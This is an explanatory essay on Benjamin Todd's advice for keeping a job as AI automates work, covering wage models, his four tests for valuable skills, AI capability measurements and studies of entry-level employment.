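# Benjamin Todd's advice on how not to lose your job to AI

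## What Todd advises and why he expects wages to rise before they fall

Benjamin Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. He writes about how individuals can prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. He began with "How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?", posted to his Substack newsletter on 22 December 2024. 80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI* (June 2025) is the main statement of his advice. Later that year he discussed skills, saving and resilience in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)*. A revised version of the June article, 80,000 Hours' *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?*, is a chapter of his 2026 book, *80,000 Hours*. Todd cites a May 2023 Microsoft survey of 31,000 people in which 49% feared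 that AI would replace their jobs.

Todd advises people to learn the skills that AI makes more valuable, and to keep adapting as those skills change. He offers four tests for finding such skills, and his first recommendation is to learn to use AI for real work. This advice depends on his view, which many people find surprising, that automation will push average wages up before it pushes them down, if it ever does. He therefore expects a period in which the right skills pay unusually well.

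### Partial automation and the bottleneck

Todd treats a job as a bundle of tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the price of that task falls towards what the machine costs to run, and anyone who sold only that skill loses out. But the employer still needs people for the other tasks. Because the automated task is now cheap and plentiful, the others become bottlenecks, meaning they limit how much the business can produce, and people who can do them become worth more. Both effects operate at once under partial automation, when machines do some of the work and people do the rest.

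His main example is the bank teller. Cash machines spread through American banks in the 1990s, and the number of tellers per branch fell from 21 to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Total teller employment rose for two decades, while tellers spent less time counting money and more time talking to customers.

If tellers per branch fell from 21 to 13, as in Todd's figures, the number of branches had to grow by about 62% (21/13 ≈ 1.62) to keep total teller employment level, and by more than that for it to rise. Todd doesn't state this condition or give a branch count. His chart of American teller numbers from 1985 to 2008 shows the total holding steady and then climbing, so if the per-branch figures describe the average bank, the number of branches must have grown by more than that.

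In 1994 Congress passed the Riegle-Neal Act, which allowed banks to open branches across state lines, so banks would presumably have opened some of the new branches even without cash machines. Todd doesn't mention deregulation in either version of the story, and his numbers can't separate its effect from that of cash machines. The case is good evidence that a job can grow while machines take over its best-known task, but weaker evidence that the machines caused the growth.

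Todd adds that teller employment peaked in 2008 and then declined, probably because online banking replaced much more of the work than cash machines had.

Employment in cotton textiles rose and fell in the same way, on a larger scale. In the notes to the 2026 chapter, 80,000 Hours draws on the economist James Bessen's 2019 paper *Automation and jobs*. Output per worker in American cotton textiles grew by around 3% a year from 1820 to 1900, or more than tenfold in total. Employment still went from tens of thousands of workers to hundreds of thousands, because cloth became so cheap that people bought far more of it. Once people had all the cheap cloth they wanted, further gains in productivity cut jobs, and by 2011 the industry employed only 16,000 people. In general, employment grows for as long as sales grow faster than output per worker. Todd admits that he can't predict when demand will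 run out.

Radiologists are his example of a profession still on the way up. US government surveys counted 29,530 in May 2021 and 31,960 in May 2023, a rise of about 8%, although some people had expected AI to replace them. Training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. Todd attributes this to reading routine images being only a small part of the job. The study he cites, which followed 14 radiologists in Vancouver for a month, only partly supports this, since they spent 36.4% of their time interpreting images. If AI eliminated that time and the rest of the work per patient stayed the same, each radiologist could handle about 57% more patients, and demand would have to grow by that much to keep all of them employed. Demand may well grow that much. In his conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan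 (2026) points out that radiologists have adopted AI with enthusiasm, and that faster and cheaper work attracts more demand.

More jobs don't always mean better pay, because a worker gains from a bottleneck only if other people can't quickly fill it. Ride-hailing apps made it much easier to become a taxi driver, and by Todd's account the number of drivers tripled while their wages fell by about 20%.

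### From one job to average wages

Todd extends his argument from single occupations to wages in general by arguing that automation makes society richer, and that the extra spending raises demand for the work people still do. He points to farming, which once employed almost everyone and now employs a couple of percent of workers in rich countries, where he estimates incomes are around 100 times their old level. South Korea made much of that transition in a single generation.

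Economic theory supports this, with conditions. *Low-Skill and High-Skill Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2017) models the opposing forces. Automation lowers the wages of the workers it displaces and affects other workers' wages through ripple effects, while higher productivity pushes wages up. *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) presents a more optimistic theorem, in which average wages rise whenever investment goods such as machines become cheaper relative to consumer goods. Under both results, particular groups can lose even as the average wage rises. The same is true of Todd's argument, and his advice is in effect a plan for individuals to be among those who gain.

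For AI, Todd relies on an estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that studies the economics of AI. According to 80,000 Hours, Epoch estimates that people could do about a third of all work tasks remotely, and that automating all of these remote tasks would raise GDP two- to tenfold. Todd infers that wages for the remaining tasks would probably rise by a similar factor.

American data do not yet show such a rise. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, quotes that economist, Peter McCrory, as seeing no significant impact of AI on the US labour market. Two months later, Hale (2026), in *Study provides 'early evidence' that AI could be holding back US wage growth*, reported a finding contrary to Todd's forecast. Neither report refutes him, because he is describing an economy with far more automation than firms had carried out by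 then. But for now, the case for an initial rise in wages rests on theory and on evidence from older technologies.

### Full automation and the last one percent

Todd takes seriously the possibility of full automation, in which machines can do every economically useful task. Here he draws on a second piece of work from Epoch AI, the simulation model *GATE* (2025). In the model, investment buys computing power and better algorithms, which let AI perform a growing share of tasks and supply more "digital workers" for each task it can perform. This raises output, part of which funds further investment.

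In the scenario Todd reports in the 2026 chapter, AI can do 10% of economically important tasks in 2026 and all of them by the early 2030s. Wages rise about tenfold by around 2037, then crash to zero as the last human bottlenecks disappear. If people remain necessary for just 1% of tasks, wages never crash.

A much simpler model than Epoch AI's shows why that last 1% matters so much. Suppose production needs every task in fixed proportions, like the parts of a car, and machines do their tasks in unlimited quantity at almost no cost. People do a share *s* of the tasks. Since all workers can move to those tasks, output per worker can rise by a factor of up to 1/*s*. That limit is 2 when people do half the tasks, 10 when they do a tenth, and 100 when they do a hundredth. As the human share shrinks, human work becomes a tighter bottleneck, so an extra worker adds more output. At *s* = 0 the formula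 breaks down. Production no longer needs people, and an employer has no reason to pay someone more than it costs to have a machine do the same work.

Epoch AI instead assumes that plenty of one task can partly make up for a shortage of another. Under the same idealised conditions, if machines can do half the tasks in unlimited amounts, its formula for combining tasks lets the economy's combined labour input grow almost sixfold at the default setting, compared with twofold in the car-parts case.

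The illustration also suggests a correction to Todd's wording. He writes that wages increase indefinitely in the 1% case, but his chart shows them rising fast and then levelling off at a high level. A fixed human share would produce this pattern, since 1/*s* is a ceiling.

How much weight can the tenfold figure bear? Several of the assumptions in *GATE* matter to anyone planning a career around it:

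- By default, people whose tasks disappear move at once, and without cost, to the tasks that remain. Epoch AI describes this as a relatively aggressive assumption and notes that research on past shocks typically finds substantial friction. The model's only alternative is the opposite extreme, in which displaced workers never work again.
- No new kinds of work appear. That omission makes the model gloomier than the history of farming, where many of the better-paid jobs were ones that had not existed before.
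- All tasks lie on a single scale of difficulty, with no distinction between physical and mental work.
- The computing power needed for full automation is a guess that spans eight orders of magnitude.

Another problem is that Todd uses the model as evidence about wages, although Epoch AI's researchers write that their current version does not allow them to model prices or wages. Todd's June 2025 chart plots the marginal product of labour, the output that one more worker would add. This equals the wage in a fully competitive market, but the two can differ in a real one, with powerful employers and slow retraining. The rise and fall are therefore better read as the result of one set of assumptions, and there is little reason to trust the year 2037.

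### Would wages really collapse?

The economist Philip Trammell, whom 80,000 Hours recommends for other ways of modelling the question, doubts that theory alone can settle it. Total wages are output multiplied by labour's share of output. In almost any model, full automation greatly raises output and greatly shrinks labour's share, so total wages could rise or fall. Three small examples show how much the result depends on the details of the model. Let *K* stand for machines and equipment, *L* for labour, and *A* and *B* for how productive each is. In all three examples, machines can produce everything without people.

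| Output | What one more worker adds | As machines multiply |
|---|---|---|
| (√(AK) + √(BL))² | B + √(ABK/L) | wages rise |
| AK + BL | B | wages stay level |
| √(AK + BL) | B / (2√(AK + BL)) | wages fall towards zero |

In the first row, people and machines still complement each other a little, which is enough to make wages grow without limit. In the second, they are perfect substitutes, and wages stay the same. In the third, wages fall because of diminishing returns, since each new worker, human or robot, has fewer natural resources to work with as machines multiply. Trammell adds that wages could also fall if investors stop buying the tools that make people productive and put their money into machines that work without people.

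Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues along similar lines that wages could collapse. If AI workers multiply faster than factories and equipment, or if something essential such as land cannot expand, the shortage limits how much each extra worker can add to output. Wages could then fall to the cost of running an AI, which may be less than a human needs to survive. Epoch AI acknowledges that better technology could offset this by making labour more productive. The collapse in Todd's chart is therefore a real possibility, but it would take both machines that can do everything and a shortage that better technology does not offset.

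Narayanan objects to an earlier step in the argument. He expects economically transformative AI to arrive over a couple of decades, and he denies that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He thinks the obstacles arise when people put models to use: unreliable behaviour, old systems that need connecting, unwritten professional knowledge, and regulation. His team measured models that three leading companies released over about two years and found that capability rose sharply while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. If he is right, Epoch AI's model is weakest in assuming that computing power translates directly into automated tasks, and partial automation will last much longer than the model implies.

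Todd accepts part of this. He expects institutions to adopt AI slowly, and he notes that the world makes robots in the millions, while automating all manual work would take around a billion. But he also thinks that an AI that could fit into a company's existing workflow like a remote employee would spread much faster than earlier technologies did. His real disagreement with Narayanan is over whether such a system would need the downstream work Narayanan describes or could do most of it itself, and two years of reliability scores can't settle that question.

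### Whether the next step is the same either way

Todd argues that readers don't have to resolve this uncertainty to decide what to do next. Full automation, if it comes, will follow a period of partial automation, in which bottleneck skills become more valuable and the people who have them gain money and influence. He therefore advises readers to learn those skills, whichever outcome they expect.

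The argument works well for skills that are quick to learn. For someone at the start of 2027 who expects the collapse in 2037, a skill that takes one year to learn leaves nine years of higher pay. With a forty-year career and no collapse, it would leave thirty-nine, so the skill is probably worth learning either way. Training that takes eight years leaves two years in the first case and thirty-two in the second, so whether it is worthwhile depends on the forecast. Todd acknowledges this, calling eight years of medical school a much riskier proposition today. His claim therefore holds for which direction to take next, but not for how long to spend training.

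In the June 2025 article, Todd mentions an argument for saving more in case full automation comes, so that one depends less on government redistribution. Narayanan argues that someone who expects to be replaced within a few years may sensibly build wealth as fast as possible, whereas someone who expects AI to amplify human work should use these years to build skills, and may never get a better time to do it. One job often serves both aims, because scarce skills pay well. But someone choosing between a well-paid job that teaches little and a worse-paid one that teaches a lot needs a view on how long partial automation will last.

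## How to judge whether a skill will become more valuable

Todd judges skills rather than job titles because automation can raise employment in an occupation for years and then cut it. In his June 2025 article for 80,000 Hours, he gives four signs that a skill will gain value: AI does it badly, people need it to deploy AI, it produces something the world would buy much more of, and other people can't learn it quickly. Each sign corresponds to a standard idea in economics.

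### The four tests

A skill that is hard for AI has low substitution, meaning that an employer can't easily use a machine in place of the worker.

A skill that people need to deploy AI complements it, so the skill becomes more useful as AI improves. Todd mainly means directing AI systems: choosing which problem to work on, writing a clear specification, knowing where a model tends to fail, and taking responsibility for the result. He also includes the trades and professions that AI companies depend on, such as chip design, cybersecurity and data-centre construction. His counterexample is a tailor from a long family line who makes bespoke Neapolitan suits. AI can't easily copy the tailor's work, but better AI doesn't increase demand for it. Todd therefore expects the tailor's pay to grow roughly in line with general incomes, while pay for directing AI could grow faster.

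Demand for a product is elastic if people buy much more of it when it gets cheaper. Todd files one tax return a year, and he would still file only one if AI halved the cost. But when ride-hailing apps made taxis cheaper and more convenient, people took far more rides, and some ended up spending more on taxis than before. This difference affects how many workers an industry needs. Suppose AI makes each worker *g* times as productive and prices fall in proportion. If the elasticity of demand is *ε*, customers buy *g*^*ε* times as much, and the industry needs *g*^(*ε*−1) times as many workers. When productivity doubles, the workforce halves if elasticity is 0 (as with tax returns), stays the same if it is 1, and grows by about 41% if it is 1.5.

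If a skill takes a long time to learn, its supply is inelastic, meaning that few new workers appear when pay rises, so employers have to outbid each other. Todd contrasts this with serving at an expensive restaurant. Richer customers will eat out more and may insist on a human waiter, but many people could do the job after a little training. As a rough rule, the percentage rise in pay equals the percentage rise in demand for workers divided by the sum of two elasticities, which measure how strongly workers and employers respond to the wage. Suppose employers want 20% more workers at the old wage, and the employers' elasticity is 0.5. Pay then rises by 20% if the workers' elasticity is 0.5, but by only 5% if it is 3.5.

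Todd's example of a scarce skill is an electrician who specialises in data centres. In the 2026 chapter, 80,000 Hours reports a union rate of $59.50 an hour in Northern Virginia, where companies are building many data centres, compared with a national union average of $43.40. The electricians' union credits the building boom for the 37% gap. Some of the gap may reflect the region, though, because Northern Virginia is expensive and many jobs there pay above the national average.

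Todd's rule is that a skill should pass at least two of the four tests, and ideally all of them. Simply counting passes is too generous. The Neapolitan tailor's work passes because it is hard for AI and hard for other people to learn, yet Todd expects the tailor only to keep up with everyone else. A skill that takes years to learn and serves a growing market also passes two tests, but neither advantage helps the worker once AI does it well and cheaply. It makes more sense to require that a skill be hard for AI, and to look for complementarity as well if the aim is to outpace average pay. Demand and supply then help show how much of the gain will reach the worker.

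### Why Todd expected some tasks to resist AI

Todd starts with how developers train AI. They first train a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to predict text from the internet. This makes the model good at anything that people have written down many times, including translation, routine advice and recalling established facts. The model also learns some skills that people find difficult. Todd notes that therapy is now a popular use of chatbots, although the researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne expected social skills and creativity to resist automation.

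The internet has no comparable store of data about physical movement. To collect it, companies have to build robots and run them in the real world, which is slow and expensive. According to the 2026 chapter, a physical task also needs more data if the movements are complex, the surroundings are unpredictable or mistakes are costly. By that standard, AI would automate driving early, and surgery and plumbing much later.

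Developers then add reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The model attempts a task and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This works best when a computer can check the answer immediately, as with maths problems and code. Founding a company allows no such quick check, because it involves many judgement calls that have no clearly correct answer, and it takes years to find out whether they were right.

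Todd concludes that AI will lag on messy tasks, which lack clear instructions or a measurable outcome, and on long-horizon tasks, which take a long time to carry out and judge. One piece of evidence was AI's slow progress in the video game *Pokémon Red*, which is open-ended and takes days to play. In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed about 140 hours to beat three of the game's bosses, while an average player finishes the whole game in about 26 hours.

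Messy tasks are often long, but messiness and length are separate obstacles for AI. A long mathematical proof can take months to write, yet a computer can check every line. If Todd is right about training, AI should master such tasks much sooner than short tasks that depend on judgement.

### Work that may keep a human in the loop

Even where AI can do a task, people may want or require a person to stay involved. Todd lists seven reasons in 2025:

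- The law holds a person responsible, as with a chartered engineer.
- AI makes strange mistakes, so someone has to check work that must be reliable.
- Unions and professional bodies lobby for rules that protect their members.
- Customers prefer a human, for example as a nanny or a religious leader.
- The job needs someone physically present, as in policing or teaching.
- Large or sheltered organisations are slow to adopt new tools.
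- Someone has to tell AI systems what people want.

The 2026 version leaves out the last of these. Todd thinks that human-in-the-loop requirements could outlast AI's technical weaknesses, because some of them apply however capable AI becomes. But he doubts that they will protect much work. He writes that most people would prefer live musicians at a wedding, but most couples play a recording because it costs much less. He also suggests that if an AI judge were faster, cheaper and demonstrably fairer than a human one, society might decide that keeping a human judge isn't worth the delay.

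The wedding example suggests a way to rank the seven reasons. A customer's preference for a human protects a worker only while the customer keeps paying extra for it. Legal protection is stronger while it lasts, because it binds every competitor and no rival can undercut the worker by leaving the human out, but legislators can remove it. Demand for mistake-checking is the most vulnerable to technical progress, since it shrinks as AI becomes more reliable.

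### The skills Todd recommends

Todd applied his tests to broad skills that people can carry from job to job, and in June 2025 he settled on six.

| Skill | Why he expects it to gain value | How he would start |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI to solve real problems | Better AI gives more power to the people who direct it | Use the best current tools on real tasks at work, or join a growing company that applies AI |
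| Personal effectiveness, including social skills and fast learning | It helps in every job and multiplies other skills | Build good working habits, spend time with socially skilled people, and use AI as a tutor |
| Leadership | Management and strategy are messy, and AI lets a leader get more done | Manage a contractor or some volunteers, run a side project, and look for a mentor |
| Communications and taste | As content becomes cheap, choosing well and earning trust matter more | Build a relationship with a particular audience, for instance through a video channel |
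| Getting things done in government | Citizens will want real people to make decisions | Work for someone who is good at it, perhaps as a legislator's staffer |
| Complex physical skills | Robots lag behind, above all in unpredictable places | Take an apprenticeship in a growing field such as data-centre construction |

Personal effectiveness fits the tests least well. Nearly anyone can improve at setting goals or running meetings, and Todd's case for it rests mostly on how widely useful it is. The 2026 chapter addresses this by also considering how easily a skill transfers between jobs and how quickly a person can learn it relative to its value. Favouring speed of learning is in tension with the test that a skill be hard for others to learn. People can resolve this by looking for skills they learn faster than most, which is what Todd means when he tells readers to specialise in line with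 their unusual strengths.

80,000 Hours also rearranged the list in 2026. One group contains skills to practise in any job, and now includes looking after one's health. Another contains skills that can be the focus of a career: leadership, policy, communications and a new entry, operations management, which covers work such as recruitment and financial systems. A third contains specialist fields, including machine learning, AI governance, cybersecurity, AI hardware and expertise on China or another emerging power. Todd chose the specialist fields partly for their social impact, so that part of the list isn't a ranking of future wages.

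Complex physical skills are no longer among Todd's main recommendations. He now expects most physical work to keep pace with the economy but not clearly outpace it, and he says readers should "probably not" retrain as plumbers. Plumbing is hard to automate, but it starts from lower pay and does poorly on his other tests. He makes an exception for building data centres and for building or maintaining robots, which he thinks often become bottlenecks.

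A combination of skills may be worth more than any single skill. Todd cites the economist David Deming, who found that jobs needing both strong maths and strong social skills grew by 7.2 percentage points as a share of the American workforce between 1980 and 2012, while jobs needing strong maths but little social skill shrank by 3.3 points. This period predates modern AI, but the pattern fits Todd's view that people who can connect technical systems with the rest of an organisation will do well.

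### How the "hard for AI" test has aged

In June 2025 Todd wrote that even in software, AI could manage only tasks of about an hour, whereas most engineering projects take days. His one-hour figure was close to the best measurement available, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR's researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve showing how a model's chance of success changes with that time. A model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

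The figure has since risen sharply. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days, so on tasks of this kind, models had passed the limit Todd described within a year and a half.

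The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the exact number. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With an error of that size, a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. One reason for such uncertainty, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, is that METR's suite had few very long tasks, and researchers often had to guess how long those would take a person.

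A task's length now offers little protection from automation if a computer can check the work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a huge but fully checkable job, in 30 hours.

People have kept more of their advantage over AI in judgement, though that advantage is shrinking too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from clearly below it a year earlier.

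Paid freelance work falls between a checkable puzzle and running a company. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. But freelance projects are more clearly defined than most jobs, because they come with a brief and a deliverable. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

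AI companies' own records show a similar gap. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). So "coding" is too broad a category to score on Todd's test.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such records to dispute extrapolations of METR's trend, including one that Todd posted. Naam calculates that they overstate the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time by a factor of 133 for work inside OpenAI and 177 for Google, so the real horizons are about 12 and 9 minutes. But an 80% standard is hard to meet in real work, where some short tasks fail because the request was vague or the agent lacked access to something. At a 50% standard, OpenAI's 46% suggests a horizon of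 two or three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's figure. That gap is still large, and it supports Todd's claim that messy work is harder for AI. A horizon of two or three hours also means that AI could already do many of the shorter tasks within a messy job.

Todd noted in 2025 that robots already did many jobs in warehouses, the sort of predictable setting where he expected them to succeed first. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 made substantial progress on robotics evaluations before its release, though an evaluation can leave out much of what makes a job like plumbing difficult. If general-purpose models like this one learn to control machines well, robots may need less movement data than Todd supposed.

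### Whether directing AI is a scarce skill

Todd's top recommendation depends on people still having something to add as AI improves. People at OpenAI still do for now. According to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), they set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, while the company's agents carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

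Directing AI also matters in large software migrations, where engineers move a program to a new language or system. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2 helped its engineers complete migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Suppose one engineer supervises AI agents moving 500,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 10 days. No one could closely read 50,000 lines a day, so much of the engineer's skill would lie in dividing up the work and arranging ways to check it. The job would also suit AI unusually well, because the old program already defines what the new one should do.

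METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned participants one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older one achieved in eight, so an hour of their work went about 1.8 times as far. But this pilot compared models rather than people, so it can't show whether someone who is good at directing AI gets much more from it than a beginner does. Todd's advice depends on that being true, because if newer models become easy for anyone to direct, the skill will be useful but not scarce.

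### Scoring a bookkeeper's tasks

The tests are easier to apply to the parts of a job than to the whole. A bookkeeper who serves small businesses might score the work like this:

| Task | Hard for AI? | Needed to deploy AI? | Would clients buy much more? | Hard for others to learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering and categorising transactions | No | No | No | No |
| Matching the books to bank statements | No | No | No | No |
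| Getting missing receipts and explanations from clients | Partly | No | No | No |
| Setting up AI bookkeeping tools and catching their errors | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Helping an owner decide whether the business can afford to hire | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |

Entering and matching transactions fail every test. The records are digital, it's easy to check whether the totals agree, and a business needs only one set of books however cheap they become. Chasing receipts is messier, but it's easy to learn and businesses don't want more of it. Advice on hiring does best, because it depends on knowing the owner's plans and appetite for risk, and many small firms that can't afford a finance director might pay for a few hours of one's time.

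Suppose the bookkeeper spends 24 of 40 weekly hours on entry and matching. If AI takes over that work, serving the same clients takes only 16 hours, so one person could serve two and a half times as many. If the number of clients in the area stays the same, four bookkeepers could then do the work of ten. The bookkeeper could start by handing one client's matching to an AI tool, recording its mistakes, and using the time saved to work on a cash forecast with the owner.

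## How to choose a job or a course of study

Someone choosing a first job or a degree has to commit earlier and with less information than the bookkeeper, who already has clients and can move towards safer tasks one at a time. For people making that choice, Todd also lists the kinds of work whose future he finds most uncertain.

### Work with an uncertain future

In his June 2025 article for 80,000 Hours, Todd lists routine white-collar work, coding and applied science, visual creation, and predictable manual jobs as work that AI could automate, at least in part. He doesn't predict that all these kinds of work will shrink, because partial automation can raise employment for years, as it did for bank tellers.

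AI easily learns routine white-collar work, such as administration, translation, standard reports and straightforward analysis, partly because computers can record each step as people do it. Todd also relies on research by the economist Mike Webb. Patents for automating a task usually come before the automation itself, so Webb compared the wording of patents with descriptions of job tasks. He found that the next wave of automation would mostly affect routine analysis, such as the work of laboratory technicians and optometrists. These tasks are common in jobs between the 70th and 90th percentiles of income, or about $100,000 to $200,000 a year in the United States.

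Around 2015, 80,000 Hours told many people to learn to code, and that advice worked out well. According to its 2026 chapter, the number of American software developers rose from 1.35 million in 2015 to 2.08 million in 2024. Todd now calls the question of whether to learn coding "much more ambiguous". Developer employment was flat in 2024, though he blames higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom more than AI. He suspects that spending a month or two learning to code has become more valuable, because AI tutors speed up learning and a beginner can now build much more. Years of study may have become less valuable. For data science, he would similarly learn the concepts quickly and leave the standard analyses to AI.

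Special-effects artists and animators suffered large layoffs in 2024, while employment of graphic designers held steady. AI still struggled to keep images consistent and follow detailed instructions, but Todd thought developers might fix this within a few years. Among manual workers, he worried most about drivers and said mass layoffs within five years wouldn't surprise him. Robots had not yet reduced warehouse employment, perhaps because online shopping had grown even faster than the use of robots.

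### The professions and the top-heavy firm

Todd calls his forecasts for particular professions "total speculations". He expects senior lawyers to use AI for research, review the important decisions and talk to clients, while routine legal work needs fewer people. Strategy consultants may do better because clients will want advice on using AI, and consultancies may keep hiring juniors to train future partners. He is more pessimistic about accountants because they do less novel strategic work. He expects them to concentrate on complex cases, and there may be fewer of them. In healthcare, he expects workers to spend less time on diagnosis, monitoring and paperwork and more on physical treatment. He expects their wages to hold steady but possibly grow more slowly.

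By 2026 Todd's tone was sharper, and he wrote that nobody should train as a lawyer, accountant, financial analyst, actuary, writer, translator or graphic designer without first thinking seriously about AI.

Many of these forecasts assume that firms will change shape. Law firms and consultancies are traditionally pyramids, with many juniors doing routine work for a few seniors. Todd expects AI to take over the bottom layers first, leaving top-heavy firms in which managers oversee AI agents. He credits Luke Drago with the name "pyramid replacement" for this change. A similar shift has already happened in finance, where a few quantitative analysts, often highly paid, replaced a larger number of traders.

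Total employment needn't fall, because cheaper work could make more firms viable. But if the total stays the same and juniors make up a smaller share of it, there are still fewer junior jobs.

### Todd's advice on jobs and training

This creates a problem for graduates, because people used to learn leadership by starting in the jobs that AI now threatens. Todd advises them to skip those jobs where they can. Ideally they would find a role that teaches leadership straight away under a good mentor. Otherwise, he suggests small, growing organisations, where new staff get varied responsibilities sooner than in a large company. He especially likes startups that apply AI to a real problem. People who can't get such a job can run a side business, a blog or a community project, or manage a contractor in their current role. He also suggests work that depends on physical presence or social skill, such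 as mediation, event organising or luxury tourism.

However, startups may be reluctant to hire beginners. In *How AI agents "radicalized" a top Meta exec into quitting her job* (2026), the journalist Casey Newton recalls the founder of the startup Wabi saying she had stopped hiring junior engineers. Recent research also suggests that startups built around AI may be smaller and employ more senior people. So a graduate should check whether a startup has actually hired and trained beginners before counting on it as an alternative to the usual career ladder.

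Todd is wary of long training such as PhDs and medicine, because AI could change a profession before the student enters it. He would make exceptions for people who can reach real expertise, do useful work while studying, expect slow AI progress or lack good alternatives. He doesn't object to one or two years of training.

Todd thinks most students should finish college, since a degree still greatly improves their chances of getting a job. The case for dropping out is stronger than it used to be, but he usually advises against it without an offer of paid work. A student could instead finish the degree faster, or use summer projects to get such an offer sooner.

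His immediate steps are modest:

- This week, find one new way to use AI in a current or desired job.
- This month, choose one of his six recommended skills and plan one or two steps towards learning it.
- This quarter, consider whether a bigger change would help.

### Are entry-level jobs disappearing?

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at American firms that use the payroll company ADP. The study sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to AI, then tracked employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026.

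Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the most exposed groups was about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

The details fit Todd's account well. Employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, but the young people already in those jobs didn't quit or get dismissed more often. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where people use it to assist their own work.

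The study can't show that AI caused the decline, as its authors acknowledge. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and were already falling back before ChatGPT, although by November 2022 they had only returned to their position before the boom. Adjusting for education makes a bigger difference to the estimate. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but by only 9 once the researchers allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation. The smaller figure is the better guide if graduates were struggling for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling, but the larger one is better if AI hurts graduates because it is good at what colleges teach.

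The ADP figures also show a larger gap between the most and least exposed groups than national figures do. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was about 13 points at ADP's firms but only 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, too small to distinguish from zero. In professional, information and financial services, however, the gaps in the two sources are similar, at 23 and 21 points. Those sectors contain many of the office jobs Todd has in mind, so his claim has better support there than in the economy as a whole.

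### Why other studies find little effect

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), a Danish study, had data that the American study lacked on which workers and employers used AI chatbots. The researchers surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 exposed occupations, in late 2024. They used government records to compare how pay and hours had changed since ChatGPT's release for users and non-users in the same occupation. The differences were close to zero, and the researchers could rule out average effects larger than 2% after two years. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not cut early-career jobs more than other workplaces.

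But early-career employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, as it did in the United States. The Danish study casts doubt on AI as the cause. Remote work, interest rates or poorer schooling might explain a decline that affects firms with and without chatbots alike. Many employers may also have held back on hiring because they expected AI to improve, whether or not they used it yet. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that their method would miss such an effect.

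The Danish data also end in December 2024, before companies widely used AI agents. Timing can't fully explain the difference from the ADP data, which already showed a large gap by then, but it limits what the Danish result implies for 2026. Clara Shih, then an executive at Meta, told Newton that she began taking down entry-level job postings in autumn 2025, after agents let one or two people do the work of a whole product team. Newton also notes that Meta's plan to cut up to 60% of its staff failed, partly because its agents underperformed.

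The newest figures are more reassuring. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses a US government household survey that runs to August 2026. It covers graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August, when new graduates normally have the most trouble finding work. Their unemployment rate didn't spike compared with the previous four summers, and it didn't rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but didn't change the result.

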